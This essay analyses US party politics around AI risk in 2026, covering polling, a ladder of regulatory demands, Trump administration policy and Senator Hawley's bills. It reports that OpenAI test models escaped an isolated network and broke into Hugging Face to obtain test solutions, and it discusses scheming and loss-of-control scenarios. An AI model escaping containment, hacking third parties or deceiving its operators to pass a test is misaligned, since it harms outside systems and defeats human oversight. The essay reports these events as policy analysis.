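# Which US Party Is Likelier to Take Up AI Risk as Its Own Issue

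## What it means for a party to claim AI risk, and how the issue reached Congress

Artificial intelligence became a national political issue in the United States during 2026. People in both parties worried about the technology, and more than a thousand employees of the companies building it asked the federal government to help develop ways to slow it down. Yet by early December neither major party had committed to stopping development of the most advanced systems. Bernie Sanders, the Vermont senator who caucuses with the Democrats, had called for a stop, but the Democratic leadership had not adopted his demand.

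In a poll that the Associated Press and the research organisation NORC published in October, 64% of adults said AI was developing too fast, 27% said the pace was about right and 8% said it was too slow (Ortutay and Sanders, 2026, *Most Americans think artificial intelligence is developing too fast*). Eight in ten thought the government should make it a priority to protect workers and keep AI under human control (AP-NORC, 2026, *Most adults think AI is developing too fast*). Only about half said the same about promoting innovation, and slightly fewer about competing with China. Few people thought either party had an advantage in handling AI. Although 67% disapproved of President Donald Trump's handling of it, this had not given the Democrats a clear lead.

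Saying that AI development is "too fast" does not commit a person to any particular remedy. The Associated Press interviewed, among others, a science teacher in Utah who complained that Trump would not regulate the companies and a truck driver in Minnesota who feared losing his job to self-driving trucks. One would have to specify what would stop, and for how long, to know whether either would support a party that promised to stop AI development.

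Frontier AI means the most capable general-purpose AI systems at a given time. A handful of companies build them, including OpenAI, Anthropic and Google. Superintelligence means AI that exceeds human ability across most or all intellectual tasks, though bills define it differently. The danger that most alarms people inside the companies is loss of control, in which a system pursues an end its makers did not intend and they cannot correct it or shut it down in time. They worry more as AI takes over designing its successors, because each new generation could then arrive before anyone has understood the last. *Pacing the Frontier* (2026), a statement that 1,171 employees of frontier AI companies signed in July, describes a real risk of this kind. The signatories, who include OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, believe the tools for deliberately pacing automated AI development do not yet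 exist, and they asked the US government to support an international effort to develop them.

### The ladder of demands

People who want the government to act on frontier AI may want any of five things. From the mildest to the most severe:

1. Disclosure and testing. Companies test their models for dangerous abilities and report what they find. California and New York already require developers to test frontier models and publish a summary of the results, as Anthropic's *Policy on the AI Exponential* notes.
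2. Federal approval before release. A company may build a model but may not offer it to customers until a federal agency clears it, much as a drug maker needs clearance to sell a medicine.
3. Slowdown. Development continues at a lower speed, whether companies agree to this among themselves or a law compels them.
4. Pause. Development of advanced AI stops until stated conditions are met.
5. Ban. The law permanently forbids anyone to build a stated kind of AI, usually superintelligence.

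Here, "halt" means a pause or a ban. Disclosure and approval rules leave companies free to build what they like, but a slowdown or anything stronger would restrict development itself.

Most of the bills that have drawn support from both parties propose relatively mild measures. Ted Lieu, a California Democrat, and Nathaniel Moran, a Texas Republican, have a bill that would require developers of the most powerful systems to keep a "kill switch", a means for people to shut a system down. It would also authorise federal officials to step in when a system is causing harm. A company could comply with the bill and still train larger models at full speed.

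Mike Johnson, the Republican Speaker of the House, shows how a party can accept weaker measures on AI and refuse the strongest. In September he said lawmakers would "potentially" need to impose guardrails on AI. He also said, as Shepard and Birnbaum (2026) reported in *AI Fears pair Bernie with Bannon*, "We cannot have a moratorium on the development of AI," because the United States would lose the race, which Republicans see as a race against China. A testing law would require time and paperwork from American companies but leave them in the race, whereas a pause would take them out of it unless China stopped too. A Republican who reasons this way can vote for testing, campaign on having made AI safe and oppose a halt without contradicting himself. Broad support for regulating AI is therefore poor evidence of support for halting it.

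### Claiming an issue, and three tests

A party claims an issue when it makes the issue central to its message and more voters trust that party than its rival to handle it. Political scientists call the result issue ownership, and the textbook American example is the Democrats' advantage on health care. Both conditions matter because a party can talk about a subject for years without persuading anyone, or hold an inherited advantage on a subject its candidates never mention. The October poll suggests that neither party had an advantage in voters' trust on AI.

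A party could win that trust by promising tests and audits, without proposing a halt. Claiming a halt as its own issue is harder, because the party would have to make a pause or a ban part of its message, and voters would have to trust it to carry one out. Whether a party could do so depends on its base, its donors and its worldview.

The base is the voters and activists a party relies on most. It matters whether they favour a halt and how much AI affects their vote, which pollsters call salience. A person can favour a pause and still vote on the price of diesel. Donors matter because a halt would cost AI companies and their investors far more than a testing law would, so a party that depends on their money has a reason to stay low on the ladder. Worldview means the beliefs about government, business and the nation that a party argues from. A halt needs a federal government willing to order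 some of the country's richest companies to stop, and probably some agreement with China. Each party has members who would find one of those easy to defend and the other hard. The tests can conflict, for instance when a party's voters want limits that its largest donors are paying to prevent.

### The factions

Trump has treated AI as something to build quickly and regulate little since his first day back in office, and he called the warnings of September 2026 a hoax. David Sacks, his former AI czar, says companies that call the pace of frontier AI too fast can slow themselves down without asking Washington to restrain their competitors. *Washington's AI paralysis* (Basu, 2026) describes other Republicans who have moved some way toward claiming the issue. John Thune, the party's leader in the Senate, was working with the Democrat Amy Klobuchar on a plan to make companies test for catastrophic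 risks and report them. Josh Hawley of Missouri was investigating AI's "existential risk", meaning its potential to end humanity. Mike Rogers, a Trump ally and the party's Senate nominee in Michigan, said development must slow so that government could catch up. Outside Congress, Steve Bannon, the architect of Trump's 2016 victory, speaks for a populist right that distrusts the AI billionaires. He would rather Trump use executive power than wait for legislation.

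According to Basu, Democrats agreed that the issue was urgent but had no shared position on what to do about it. Sanders and Greg Casar, a Texas congressman, want to pause advanced AI and ban superintelligence. Ruben Gallego of Arizona proposed a bipartisan select committee with subpoena power. Chris Van Hollen of Maryland demanded that OpenAI open its models to federal safety reviews, which is close to requiring approval before release, except that reviewers would not necessarily have the power to block a model. Former President Barack Obama was privately urging the party to make AI a top priority.

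### July to November 2026

On 16 July Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets for other developers, disclosed that an autonomous AI agent had broken into its systems. It did not know whose agent it was. Five days later OpenAI announced that its own models were responsible (The Record, *OpenAI models behind breach of Hugging Face systems, companies say*). OpenAI (2026) explained that it had been running an internal test of how well its models could carry out cyberattacks, and had reduced their usual refusals for the test. It meant the models to stay inside an isolated network, but they found a way onto the internet, inferred that Hugging Face might hold the solutions to the test, and broke in to get them. To reconstruct the attack, Hugging Face ran its own AI agents over a log of more than 17,000 events (*Security incident disclosure*, 2026).

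OpenAI concluded that the models had fixated on the narrow goal of solving the test and had gone to extreme lengths to do it. OpenAI had also left its deployment safeguards off, so the breach is limited evidence of how a model behaves in ordinary public use. It is more useful for choosing between rungs of the ladder, because one of the models was a research prototype that OpenAI never intended to release, and a rule requiring federal approval before release would not have covered it. Anthropic disclosed break-ins by its own models at about the same time.

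Jacob Coxon, who had spent three years doing research at OpenAI and Anthropic, announced his resignation from Anthropic on 8 September. He accused both companies of "gambling with our lives" in a race to build self-improving superintelligence, and wrote that the people building AI earnestly believed it could kill everyone by the end of the decade. His posts reached more than 100 million people overnight, according to *Anthropic researcher's resignation sends warning about the dangers of AI development* (Huamani, 2026). He left two months before his shares would have vested, Axios' *Scoop* (2026) reported, which made it harder to dismiss his warning as a way of advertising how powerful AI products are, as critics often do when AI companies talk this way. Several researchers still at Anthropic publicly agreed with him. His posts are evidence of what people building AI believe, though they don't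 settle whether that belief is right.

Solender (2026), in *Congress gripped by AI panic after doomsday warnings*, found that within days dozens of members of Congress, most of them Democrats, had called for urgent action. Anna Paulina Luna, a Florida Republican, wanted a special session. Not all Democrats were alarmed. The senior Democrat on one committee said of Coxon, "I think he's wrong," and added that people who made extreme predictions usually damaged their own credibility. The House had four working days left before the election, and many Democrats were already talking about AI as a task for 2027.

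On 12 September Dario Amodei, the chief executive of Anthropic, published *We Must Pace the Frontier*, an essay calling on the industry to slow down (Amodei, 2026). One reason, he wrote, was that AI had been advancing drastically faster since about the summer, mainly because it was helping to build the next generation of AI. The other was the Hugging Face breach. He feared that within six to twelve months a similar swarm of agents, more capable and no better behaved, could take over the entire internet with a persistent network of hijacked computers and do hundreds of billions of dollars of damage.

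His plan has three steps. First, each frontier company would give outside evaluators the kind of access its employees have, to check its safety practices and report incidents. Anthropic committed to this immediately and called on governments to require other frontier companies to do the same. Second, companies in democratic countries would agree on common safety standards and on limits to the rate of unchecked progress, with government help where the law prevents such agreements. Third, democratic governments would try to reach an agreement with authoritarian ones, as far as anyone can verify compliance.

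Amodei thinks a pause made little sense when people proposed one in 2023, because researchers could learn little about the dangers from the weak models of that time. Now, he argues, an extra year or two of work on current models could greatly reduce the risk. He proposes combining testing with a slowdown, short of a pause, and says that pacing "does not mean halting model training or technical progress".

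Two rivals endorsed Amodei's call the same day. *Top AI Leaders Call for AI Slowdown* (Day, 2026) reported that Sam Altman, who runs OpenAI, promised, like Amodei, to admit independent evaluators, and that Elon Musk of SpaceXAI wrote "Dario is right." Murphy (2026), in *Sam Altman, Elon Musk Back Anthropic CEO's Call to Slow AI Development*, counted three chief executives calling for a global slowdown, but the two rivals had pledged less than that. Altman's specific promise concerned evaluators, the first of Amodei's steps, and Musk's statement contained no promise.

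The endorsements gave politicians cover. Rogers said Amodei's warning had convinced him. The endorsements also gave critics of the industry something to attack. Karpf (2026), in *Who Should Pace the Frontier?*, agreed that a commercial race makes the risks worse, but asked whether Anthropic should be setting the pace when it was winning that race and preparing to sell shares to the public. Bannon accused the chief executives of wanting the public to carry the risk while they kept the profits. Shepard and Birnbaum reported that Sanders called the pledges a start but not enough, saying that a driver speeding towards a cliff has to "hit the brakes", not just ease off the accelerator.

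Congress did neither before the election. *AI panic sparks rare bipartisan moment on Capitol Hill* (Solender, 2026) describes several cross-party efforts, including a push by Hawley and the Democrat Richard Blumenthal for a vote on their bill to create a federal programme to assess and monitor AI systems. Johnson signalled that the House would not act before its recess. *What Trump has said about AI kill switch as Democrats take Congress* (Giella, 2026) reports that the Senate blocked a bill from John Kennedy, a Louisiana Republican, to require an emergency shutdown button.

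In November the Democrats won both chambers. Within days they were preparing many bills on AI systems and data centres for January 2027, according to AsiaOne's *Democrats planning flood of AI bills when they take control of Congress* (2026). A month later, Associated Press' *Beyond Nvidia, Democrats Set Sights on Preventing AI’s Worst Harms* (2026) reported that Democrats said AI's rapid growth demanded action. Trump had promised to become "Mr. Veto" if his party lost, so many of these bills may never become law. They will still show where the party stands, but a vote for a bill that the president is expected to veto is weaker evidence because it carries less political risk than a vote for one that will take effect, although donors will notice either way.

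Before the new majority took office, its members were already proposing different responses to AI risk. On 24 November, Axios reported that employees at OpenAI and Anthropic increasingly feared their strongest models could not be safely released. *The flashing red lights couldn't be brighter* (Mills, 2026) collected the responses of four senators. Brian Schatz of Hawaii called it indefensible to delay until the next year. Mark Kelly of Arizona asked for safeguards and for independent examiners inside the companies. Van Hollen said Congress must act, and Sanders was the only one of the four to ask for a pause.

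## The Trump administration's AI Action Plan and its case for speed

Trump's policy on AI took shape well before the alarm of 2026. On returning to office in January 2025, he revoked Joe Biden's 2023 order on AI oversight and told his staff to write a plan for American dominance in AI. The White House published the plan, *America's AI Action Plan* (2025), that July. It is the fullest statement of acceleration, the policy of building AI as fast as possible with few rules. Michael Kratsios, the president's science adviser, signed it with David Sacks, then his adviser on AI and cryptocurrency, and Marco Rubio, his national security adviser and secretary of state. Time reported that Trump promised at the launch to do "whatever it takes to lead the world in artificial intelligence".

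The AI Action Plan compares competition in AI to the space race. It predicts that the country with the largest AI industry will set the world's AI standards and get most of the economic and military benefits. Its measures fall under three pillars: innovation, infrastructure, and diplomacy and security.

### The three pillars

The innovation pillar is largely deregulation. Federal agencies are to find and repeal rules that "unnecessarily hinder AI development or deployment". The Federal Trade Commission, which polices unfair business practices, is to review the investigations it began under Biden and make sure none rests on a theory of liability that unduly burdens AI innovation. Agencies that award AI funding are to consider how heavily a state regulates AI before giving that state money, although the Action Plan also says Washington should not interfere with a state's right to pass "prudent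 laws". The government would encourage open-weight models, which anyone may download and modify, but would let developers decide whether to release them.

The infrastructure pillar, whose slogan is "Build, Baby, Build!", would exempt many data centres from a full environmental review, open federal land to them, and keep existing power stations running to supply them. Under the diplomacy and security pillar, American companies would sell allies complete AI systems, from chips to applications, while Washington tightened export controls on rivals. Officials would explore using location checks built into advanced chips to find any that had reached a country of concern, and would write new export controls on components for chipmaking machinery.

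The plan says more about safety than Trump's later statements would suggest. It states that "the inner workings of frontier AI systems are poorly understood" and that engineers often cannot explain why a model produced a particular output. It proposes a research programme under the Pentagon's advanced research agency on interpretability (working out what happens inside a model), controlling AI systems and making them harder to attack. The Center for AI Standards and Innovation, a testing office in the Commerce Department, would evaluate frontier models for national security risks, including help with cyberattacks and chemical, biological or nuclear weapons. Other agencies would prepare for AI failures that disrupt critical services. LawAI, a legal research institute, welcomed the sections on evaluation and interpretability, and said that giving the government the staff and powers to guard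 against such risks should be a bipartisan priority.

These measures are near the bottom of the ladder of demands. The testing office would evaluate models "in partnership with" their developers and would have no power to stop a release or a training run. The plan's strictest safety measure concerns biology. Institutions that take federal research money would have to buy synthetic DNA from suppliers that screen orders and customers, and the government would enforce this instead of relying on "voluntary attestation". The signatories were willing to impose a binding rule where they saw a specific danger, but they did not propose one for the companies that train frontier models.

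The AI Action Plan treats the gaps in what engineers understand about AI as a reason to fund research while development continues at full speed, so that the armed forces can use AI in settings where a mistake would kill people. Amodei treats the same gaps as a reason to slow down while researchers catch up.

### State laws and the June order

An executive order cannot repeal a state law, so Trump opposed state AI laws indirectly. The White House's *Ensuring a National Policy Framework for Artificial Intelligence* (2025), an order he signed on 11 December, gave the attorney general 30 days to set up a task force whose only job is to challenge state AI laws in court. The commerce secretary had 90 days to publish a list of "onerous" state laws, and a state on that list would lose access to part of a federal broadband fund. The Federal Communications Commission was to consider a national reporting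 and disclosure standard for AI models that would override state ones. Sacks and Kratsios were to draft a bill for Congress that would override any state AI law in conflict with the order.

Trump turned to an executive order after Congress again failed to pass a moratorium on state AI laws. DLA Piper's *New Executive Order aims to preempt state AI regulation* (2025) reports that members of both parties had criticised the idea and some governors had resisted it. A draft leaked on 20 November and apparently stalled before Trump signed the final version three weeks later.

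Trump made some concessions to those critics. The bill was to exempt state laws on child safety, on data centres and other computing infrastructure, and on a state's own use of AI, but the named exemptions do not include laws about catastrophic risk. The commerce secretary's list also had to include any law that might violate the First Amendment by forcing developers to disclose information. The order could therefore reach the testing laws of California and New York, which make only the mildest demand on the ladder. Trump says that fifty different rulebooks would burden companies, especially small ones, and that he wants a single "minimally burdensome" national standard. A year later the states still had their separate laws. Smith (2026), in *What the Blue Wave Means for AI Policy*, expects the midterm results to leave that patchwork in place, though she thinks they could produce a federal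 standard.

In June 2026 the administration took a small step toward government review of frontier models. Trump had planned to sign an order on them on 21 May but postponed it because he disliked "certain aspects" of it, reportedly after calls from Sacks and other technology leaders, according to Mitchell (2026), in *Trump Signs Scaled-Back Executive Order on Preventing AI Cyber Threats*. The version he signed on 2 June, the White House's *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security*, sets up a voluntary review. A developer may give the government access to a powerful new model for up to 30 days before offering it to other trusted partners. The May draft had allowed up to 90 days, and some in the industry had pushed for 14, according to BGR's *Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security Executive Order* (2026). The National Security Agency would run classified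 tests. The law firm Ropes & Gray (2026) called the order the administration's first direct engagement with evaluating frontier models before release.

The review is voluntary, and the order requires no license or permit. The review begins only when a company is preparing to release a model, so full compliance would not have given the government a look at OpenAI's unreleased prototype before the Hugging Face breach. The order still helps show what Republicans could accept, because in it Trump agrees that federal officials should see a dangerous model before customers do.

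### The September "hoax" posts

On 14 September, two days after Amodei's essay, Trump published six posts about AI. RTL Today's *'I am the hoax buster'* (2026) quotes him calling the fear that AI will destroy the world a hoax "even wilder than the RUSSIA, RUSSIA, RUSSIA HOAX, or the Global Warming Scam". He called opponents of the technology traitors and wrote that the only guardrail AI needed was a "STRONG AND SMART (High IQ!) PRESIDENT". A week later he dismissed the warnings again and promised to press ahead with "super intelligence", according to Raw Story's *Trump scoffs at AI apocalypse warnings and vows to hit the gas* (2026).

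In *I am the Hoax Buster*, Basu (2026) writes that AI suits Trump so well because it offers him a race with China that America is winning, enormous construction projects, a rising stock market, rich men competing for his attention and now a class of experts telling him no. Basu thinks Trump has come to see the AI boom as his own achievement and the safety warnings as an attempt to take it from him. This makes it harder for other Republicans to repeat the warnings, because Trump has grouped AI risk with the Russia investigation and his impeachments, and a Republican who raises it seems to side with his enemies. Rogers raised it anyway in Michigan, a swing state where he needed voters from outside the party.

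Despite his hostility to rules, Trump boasted that day that his administration had already stopped Anthropic "from doing bad, or potentially bad" things. ABC News' *Trump calls AI risks a 'hoax,' says there is a 'SICK conspiracy'* (2026) notes that the Pentagon had tried to label the company a security risk and that the government had temporarily banned one of its more advanced models. Trump is willing to have federal officials block a frontier model when he chooses, but he objects to a general rule that would bind every company and limit his own discretion.

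Johnson rejected a moratorium in calmer terms. On television the day before Trump's posts, he said he would recall the House to vote on AI regulation "if we had the solution", but he warned against rushing into rules that Congress did not yet understand. He wanted Trump, congressional leaders and the heads of the main AI companies to meet first and agree on a common approach to safety, Basu reported. Some House Democrats asked him to delay the September recess until Congress had passed safeguards, according to CBS News' *As AI rhetoric heats up, Congress stalls on action*. Johnson's worry about hasty lawmaking is a reasonable argument for taking more time over a complicated licensing system, but a weaker one against a pause, which is a simple rule meant to give legislators and researchers time to understand the problem.

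### The argument and its weak points

The administration argues that AI will decide which country is most powerful and that China will not stop building it, so an American pause would give China the lead. It also argues that existing law and the companies themselves can deal with whatever dangers arise. Someone who accepts all these claims has no reason to want a pause, and most Republicans who oppose one rely on the claims about China.

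Trump says of AI and national power, "Whoever wins AI wins." There is good evidence for a weaker version of this claim. China's security minister, Chen Yixin, wrote in September that AI was the main battleground of global technological competition, and he singled out models from Anthropic and OpenAI for their hacking abilities. A country has a military advantage if its models can find security flaws in a rival's computer systems faster than the rival can fix them.

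But a government gains power from a weapon only if it can control it, so being first to build a superintelligence that no one controls would not be a victory. Kratsios, Sacks and Rubio accept part of this when they write that current systems are hard to use in defence because they are unpredictable. They also write that the main obstacle to benefiting from AI may be slow adoption by large organisations rather than a shortage of capable models. If that is right, the United States could stop training more powerful models for a time and still grow stronger by using existing ones in its hospitals, factories and armed forces.

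The administration has done little to test the prediction that China will not stop. The plan directs American diplomats to counter Chinese influence in international bodies and to bring allies into line on export controls, but it contains no proposal to ask Beijing for limits that would bind both countries. Chen's article is evidence both for and against Beijing agreeing to this. He warned that AI endangers China's national security, which gives Beijing a motive to want limits on American models. But the danger he described was that foreign powers would use AI to threaten social order in China, and that fear might just as well lead Beijing to build faster. Trump was due to host President Xi Jinping at the White House that same month, so he had an opportunity to find out whether Beijing would accept limits.

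A defender of the administration can answer that a Chinese promise would mean little without a way to check it. Amodei's plan has the same difficulty. Verification is a serious obstacle to a treaty, but governments could start working on it now without reducing the American lead much, and a president who wanted the option of a joint pause would do so.

Whether a pause would hand China the lead depends on the kind of pause. Trump says that the United States is ahead of China and everyone else "by a lot". If he is right, it could pause for less time than its lead and still be ahead when it resumed. Export controls would help to preserve the gap because, as the plan notes, America and its allies have near-monopolies on many parts of the chipmaking process. The plan's support for open-weight models works against this, since Chinese developers can download those models too. A pause that took effect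 only if China also stopped would not give China a lead. The argument that a pause would help China is strongest against a ban that the United States adopted alone, because a ban has no end date and China would eventually catch up. The bills and speeches of 2026 often fail to distinguish these cases, as do the Republicans who respond to them.

Trump's case that existing powers are enough is the least developed of the four. *Battle over AI escalates and Trump attacks those demanding restrictions* (Edelson, 2026) reproduces a post in which he wrote, "We already have tremendous criminal and regulatory powers over these companies!" The temporary ban on an Anthropic model suggests that some of those powers are real. But criminal law mostly punishes people after they have done harm, and a prosecution would be useless after the kind of catastrophe that Coxon and Amodei describe. Relying on a clever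 president as the guardrail works only until the next one takes office. As for the companies, OpenAI's isolated test network failed to contain its own models in July, and its chief executive, Altman, is among those asking for help. He wrote in September that "no amount of American competitive pressure should justify recklessness" and that the companies would need the government for international coordination.

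### Sacks and the charge of self-interest

Sacks makes a different argument, which does not depend on China. He thinks the leading companies are exaggerating the danger to win rules that favour them. He has described a well-funded "Doomer Industrial Complex" that includes former Biden officials. He and his podcast co-hosts suggested that the September alarm was a "psyop", a coordinated campaign of manipulation, and linked it to the election season and growing competition from open-source AI.

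The suspicion has a reasonable basis in economics. A company with thousands of employees can afford audits and licences more easily than a start-up, so regulation often protects established firms. Anthropic would gain from rules that only the largest developers could meet.

The charge is most plausible for a licensing system with high fixed costs. It is less plausible for a pause, which would keep the leading companies from selling the next generation of models while smaller rivals caught up with the current one, and least plausible for a permanent ban on the product the leading companies hope to build. In his own posts, Trump asked when the leaders of an industry had ever called for regulation that would drive them "into oblivion and bankruptcy". If strict rules would ruin the companies, as he says, then Sacks cannot be right that the companies want those rules for profit. Even a selfish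 motive would not make a warning false, and Coxon gave up money to make his. The employees who signed *Pacing the Frontier* were asking for tools that could slow their own employers down.

Sacks also argues, as Johnson has since, that companies worried about the pace can slow themselves down. The argument appeals partly because slowing down would show that the companies mean what they say. Coxon also faulted OpenAI and Anthropic for racing.

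The usual reply is that a company that slows down alone loses customers, investors and researchers to a rival that doesn't. The world's most advanced model still appears almost as soon, so the danger to the public hardly changes, and the company that cared most about it has less influence. A joint slowdown would avoid this, but competition law can forbid rivals from agreeing to hold back their products, which is why Amodei asks for government help.

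The White House's main objection to an American pause is that a country that stops alone falls behind one that does not. The same is true of a company in a commercial race, so if unilateral restraint is a mistake for the United States, it seems to be a mistake for Anthropic too. If anything, the race between American companies is easier to slow, because Congress can pass a law that binds OpenAI, Anthropic and Google at once, while no one has authority over both the United States and China.

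### Since the election, and after Trump

The Democrats' victory on 3 November has so far changed the administration's public appearances more than its policy. Three days later the White House cancelled a technology panel that was to include Mark Zuckerberg of Meta and Jensen Huang of Nvidia, according to *White House cancels tech panel including Zuckerberg and Huang* (Rowe, 2026). Later that month, outages hit email, banking and air travel. Jay Clayton, the director of national intelligence, said investigators had found no cyberattack or coordinated operation by a foreign state. Giella reported that Vice-President JD Vance told Fox News, "We don't see a crisis coming down," but added that the government had to "be prepared for everything".

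Trump's promise to veto Democratic bills still constrains the new Congress. Londono (2026), writing for the libertarian Cato Institute in *The New Congress Has a Unique Opportunity for a Sensible Approach*, sees an advantage in this, arguing that the need to win the approval of a president who favours light regulation could push Congress towards modest rules that address the main concerns and leave innovation alone. The veto also rules out a pause, because overriding it takes two-thirds of both chambers, and large numbers of Republicans would have to vote against their own president on an issue he regards as personal. A new leader could change the Republican position sooner than Congress could.

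Vance is the obvious candidate to succeed Trump, and he sounds warier of the industry. Stokel-Walker (2026), in *Where the candidates stand on AI*, describes him as an accelerationist who does not trust Silicon Valley. When the executives asked for oversight in September, Vance said it felt like a "Trojan horse". He has warned since a speech in Paris in February 2025 that large companies will use regulation to shut out small ones. In that speech, he also told European governments to avoid burdensome rules. So far, he has treated his distrust of the big AI companies as a reason to regulate them less.

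A politician who thinks these executives are too self-interested to help write the rules might also conclude that they are too self-interested to build superintelligence unsupervised. Bannon's wing of the party already argues along these lines. Galbraith (2026), in *Vance's "Frankenstein" AI defense is a blueprint for 2028*, doubts that Vance's distrust is sincere. He calls the vice-president's manner a "half-skeptical act", but also a model for Republicans who want to move beyond Trump. Vance's commitments support that doubt, so although his tone leaves him room to change his mind later, it is poor evidence that he will. Vance told his Paris audience that AI would never replace human beings, and he believes that restrictions on American companies could give Beijing a strategic advantage. He also reportedly helped return Huang, who dismisses the warnings as overblown, to the top of Nvidia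 in November.

Rubio's position is easier to infer from the Action Plan, which he signed. It gives the State Department the job of promoting American AI abroad, opposing burdensome international rules and persuading allies to join the export controls. He would have to explain away that record to campaign for a halt. An agreement with China to stop building superintelligence would open any president to accusations of weakness, but Rubio, a Republican with a long record of hostility to Beijing, could survive them more easily than a Democrat. Richard Nixon's anti-communism gave him similar protection when he went to China in 1972. Nothing in the plan suggests that Rubio wants such an agreement.

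A Republican successor could tighten AI oversight without contradicting Trump's doctrine. He could make the 30-day review of June 2026 compulsory, let officials block a model that fails it, and defend both steps as national security measures that keep American AI ahead and out of enemy hands. To pause AI development, however, he would first have to persuade his party that the race is not worth winning on these terms, or secure China's agreement.

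## Josh Hawley and the Republicans in Congress who take AI risk seriously

Josh Hawley, a Republican senator from Missouri, introduced a bill to require federal testing of frontier models, the *Artificial Intelligence Risk Evaluation Act of 2025*, with Richard Blumenthal, a Connecticut Democrat, on 29 September 2025. They introduced it eight months before Trump set up his voluntary review and almost a year before Coxon resigned from Anthropic, so Hawley was not simply reacting to the alarm of 2026.

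### The Artificial Intelligence Risk Evaluation Act

The bill applies to any AI system trained with more than 10²⁶ computing operations, which requires a very large data centre. Biden used the same figure in the order that Trump revoked. The energy secretary could propose a different definition, but it would take effect only if Congress enacted a resolution approving it. That process is slow for a technology whose developers keep getting more ability out of less computation, and a dangerous model just under the threshold would be exempt until Congress acted.

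The law would apply to a company as soon as it took steps to start a training run of that size. The company would have to join a testing programme at the Energy Department, which oversees the country's nuclear weapons laboratories, and hand over whatever the secretary requested. That could include the model's code, its training data and its weights, the numbers adjusted in training that determine how the model behaves. Companies guard their weights closely because anyone who has them can run the model. Hawley is asking for much more access than the testing laws of California and New York require.

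The programme would have to start within 90 days of the bill becoming law. Its testers would attack each model at least as skilfully as they expect real criminals or spies to, and estimate how likely it is to cause an "adverse AI incident". The term covers loss of control, use of a model as a weapon by a foreign enemy, threats to critical infrastructure, and "scheming", in which a model deceives its operators, for instance by hiding its abilities. It also covers serious damage to civil liberties, economic competition or the labour market. The Hugging Face breach would count as loss of control, because the definition includes a system that operates beyond the scope its operators intended. The definition also includes a system that "behaves contrary to its instruction", which would cover much trivial misbehaviour, such as a chatbot ignoring a request to be brief, so the testers would have to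 separate serious cases from trivial ones themselves.

A developer that refused to take part, or withheld what the secretary asked for, could not release its model and would pay at least $1 million for each day in violation. A frontier company might be able to afford the minimum fine, but not a long ban on sales. Failing a test carries no such penalty, so a company that cooperated fully could start selling its model the day after a government report found that the model deceives its operators. The bill also would not limit what a developer does with a model internally, because it defines "deploy" as giving someone outside the company access.

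That places the bill on the first rung of the ladder, disclosure and testing, although it makes the testing compulsory and government-run. Like measures on the second rung, it puts a condition on release, but developers would have to cooperate rather than win approval. It would improve on Trump's June order in one respect, by letting the Energy Department demand the weights of a model that its developer was not preparing to release. OpenAI's lawyers might still argue that the law didn't cover the prototype in the Hugging Face breach, because the bill applies to developers who build systems "for use in interstate or foreign commerce" and OpenAI never meant to release that one.

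Chemical Facility Security News' *Review* (2025), a blog post on the bill, says that it gives the department no new money and no direct power to regulate developers. But the post calls the duty to hand over information, backed by a fine, "a de facto regulatory scheme" that would be certain to grow into active regulation. Hawley and Blumenthal seem to intend that growth, since the secretary would have to send Congress a plan for permanent oversight within 360 days, with recommendations on licensing and on automatic monitoring of the hardware that trains AI. Monitoring would matter to anyone who later wanted a pause, because a government cannot enforce one without knowing who is running large training runs. The secretary would update the plan every year, and the programme would end after seven years unless Congress renewed it.

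The bill defines superintelligence as AI that can work on its own for long stretches towards broad goals, match or exceed people at most tasks, and potentially change itself in ways that could escape human control. If such a system seemed likely to arise, the programme would have to draw up options for "preventing or managing" its development, including "potential nationalization or other strategic measures". This is a striking proposal from a Republican senator, because officials would have to consider taking over some of the country's richest companies. But a government that owned the laboratories would not have to close them. It could keep building superintelligence itself to beat China.

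The bill would therefore not halt anything, but it would give a later Congress evidence about the danger and written options for dealing with it. Hawley described its purpose modestly in September 2026, saying that the administration was already doing some testing informally and that he wanted to "put a little more process around it", according to Roll Call's *AI threats confront a Congress far from erecting guardrails* (2026).

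### Children, workers and loss of control

A few weeks before he introduced the bill, Hawley spoke against transhumanism at the National Conservatism Conference, a gathering of the nationalist right in Washington. Transhumanism is the belief that people should use technology to overcome the limits of the human body and mind. He argued that a wealthy elite was building AI in this spirit and that its project was incompatible with the American belief in the worth of ordinary working people. He also wanted people to keep driving cars and trucks, as do his allies in the Teamsters union.

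Hawley's argument in that speech applies just as much to a perfectly obedient AI if it puts truck drivers out of work and makes its owners richer. That could make him a more durable opponent of superintelligence than someone who worries only about safety, because a technical solution to loss of control would not address his complaint. It could also make him easier to satisfy in the short term, since Congress can protect drivers' jobs without slowing the training of frontier models.

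Most of his other AI bills are of this narrower kind:

- A bill of January 2025 would cut American AI research and trade off from China.
- A bill he introduced with Blumenthal in July 2025 would protect people's data and hold technology companies accountable for training AI on pirated copyrighted work, according to the sponsors' announcement on Capitol Releases.
- The GUARD Act would bar companies from offering AI companions to minors.
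- A bill with the Democrat Mark Warner would make large employers report layoffs caused by AI.
- Another bill would let victims of child sexual abuse sue companies that host images of it, as Senator Hawley's office's *Hawley Expands Investigation, Demands Documents from Big Tech on AI Chatbot Policies* (2025) notes.

The last of these is part of a long campaign over children's safety. In September 2025 Hawley wrote to technology companies that more than 70% of American children were using AI chatbots and that proper safeguards often seemed to be missing. Most of his record on AI concerns children, jobs and corporate power. Loss of control is central to the Risk Evaluation Act, but even there the Act lists it alongside labour markets and civil liberties, and Blumenthal left it out when he described the threats that federal testers would look for.

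Hawley takes the AI race with China seriously. He wants to deny China American technology, and he also wants the government to inspect what American companies build. Someone who holds both views could accept a pause if export controls protected the American lead during the pause, but Hawley has not included one in any of these bills.

### The investigation of OpenAI

Loss of control became more prominent in Hawley's work after the Hugging Face breach. Within days of Coxon's resignation, he opened an investigation of OpenAI as chairman of a Senate subcommittee on disaster management. Axios reported that his letter to Sam Altman cited three Anthropic researchers who had put the chance of AI killing everyone within a decade above 10%. He called OpenAI "reckless" for not taking more drastic action once its researchers knew the agents had gone rogue, and objected that the company had redacted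 important details from its report on the breach. He sent Altman 16 questions and asked for internal documents by 1 October. He also asked Altman, "Who is held liable when AI goes rogue?" and, according to CyberScoop's *Hawley probes OpenAI over Hugging Face breach*, promised to examine "growing allegations of the existential risk of new AI products".

On 29 September Hawley announced a bill that would make AI developers liable for reckless design and users liable for reckless deployment. It would also make clear that criminal penalties for hacking apply to anyone who uses an AI agent to commit the crime. The next day he held a hearing on rogue AI, which Altman declined to attend. Roll Call's *Senators debate liability for ‘rogue’ AI agents* (2026) reports that Hawley compared AI to any other product and said its makers should pay if they build it recklessly and it shuts down a bank or a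 hospital emergency room.

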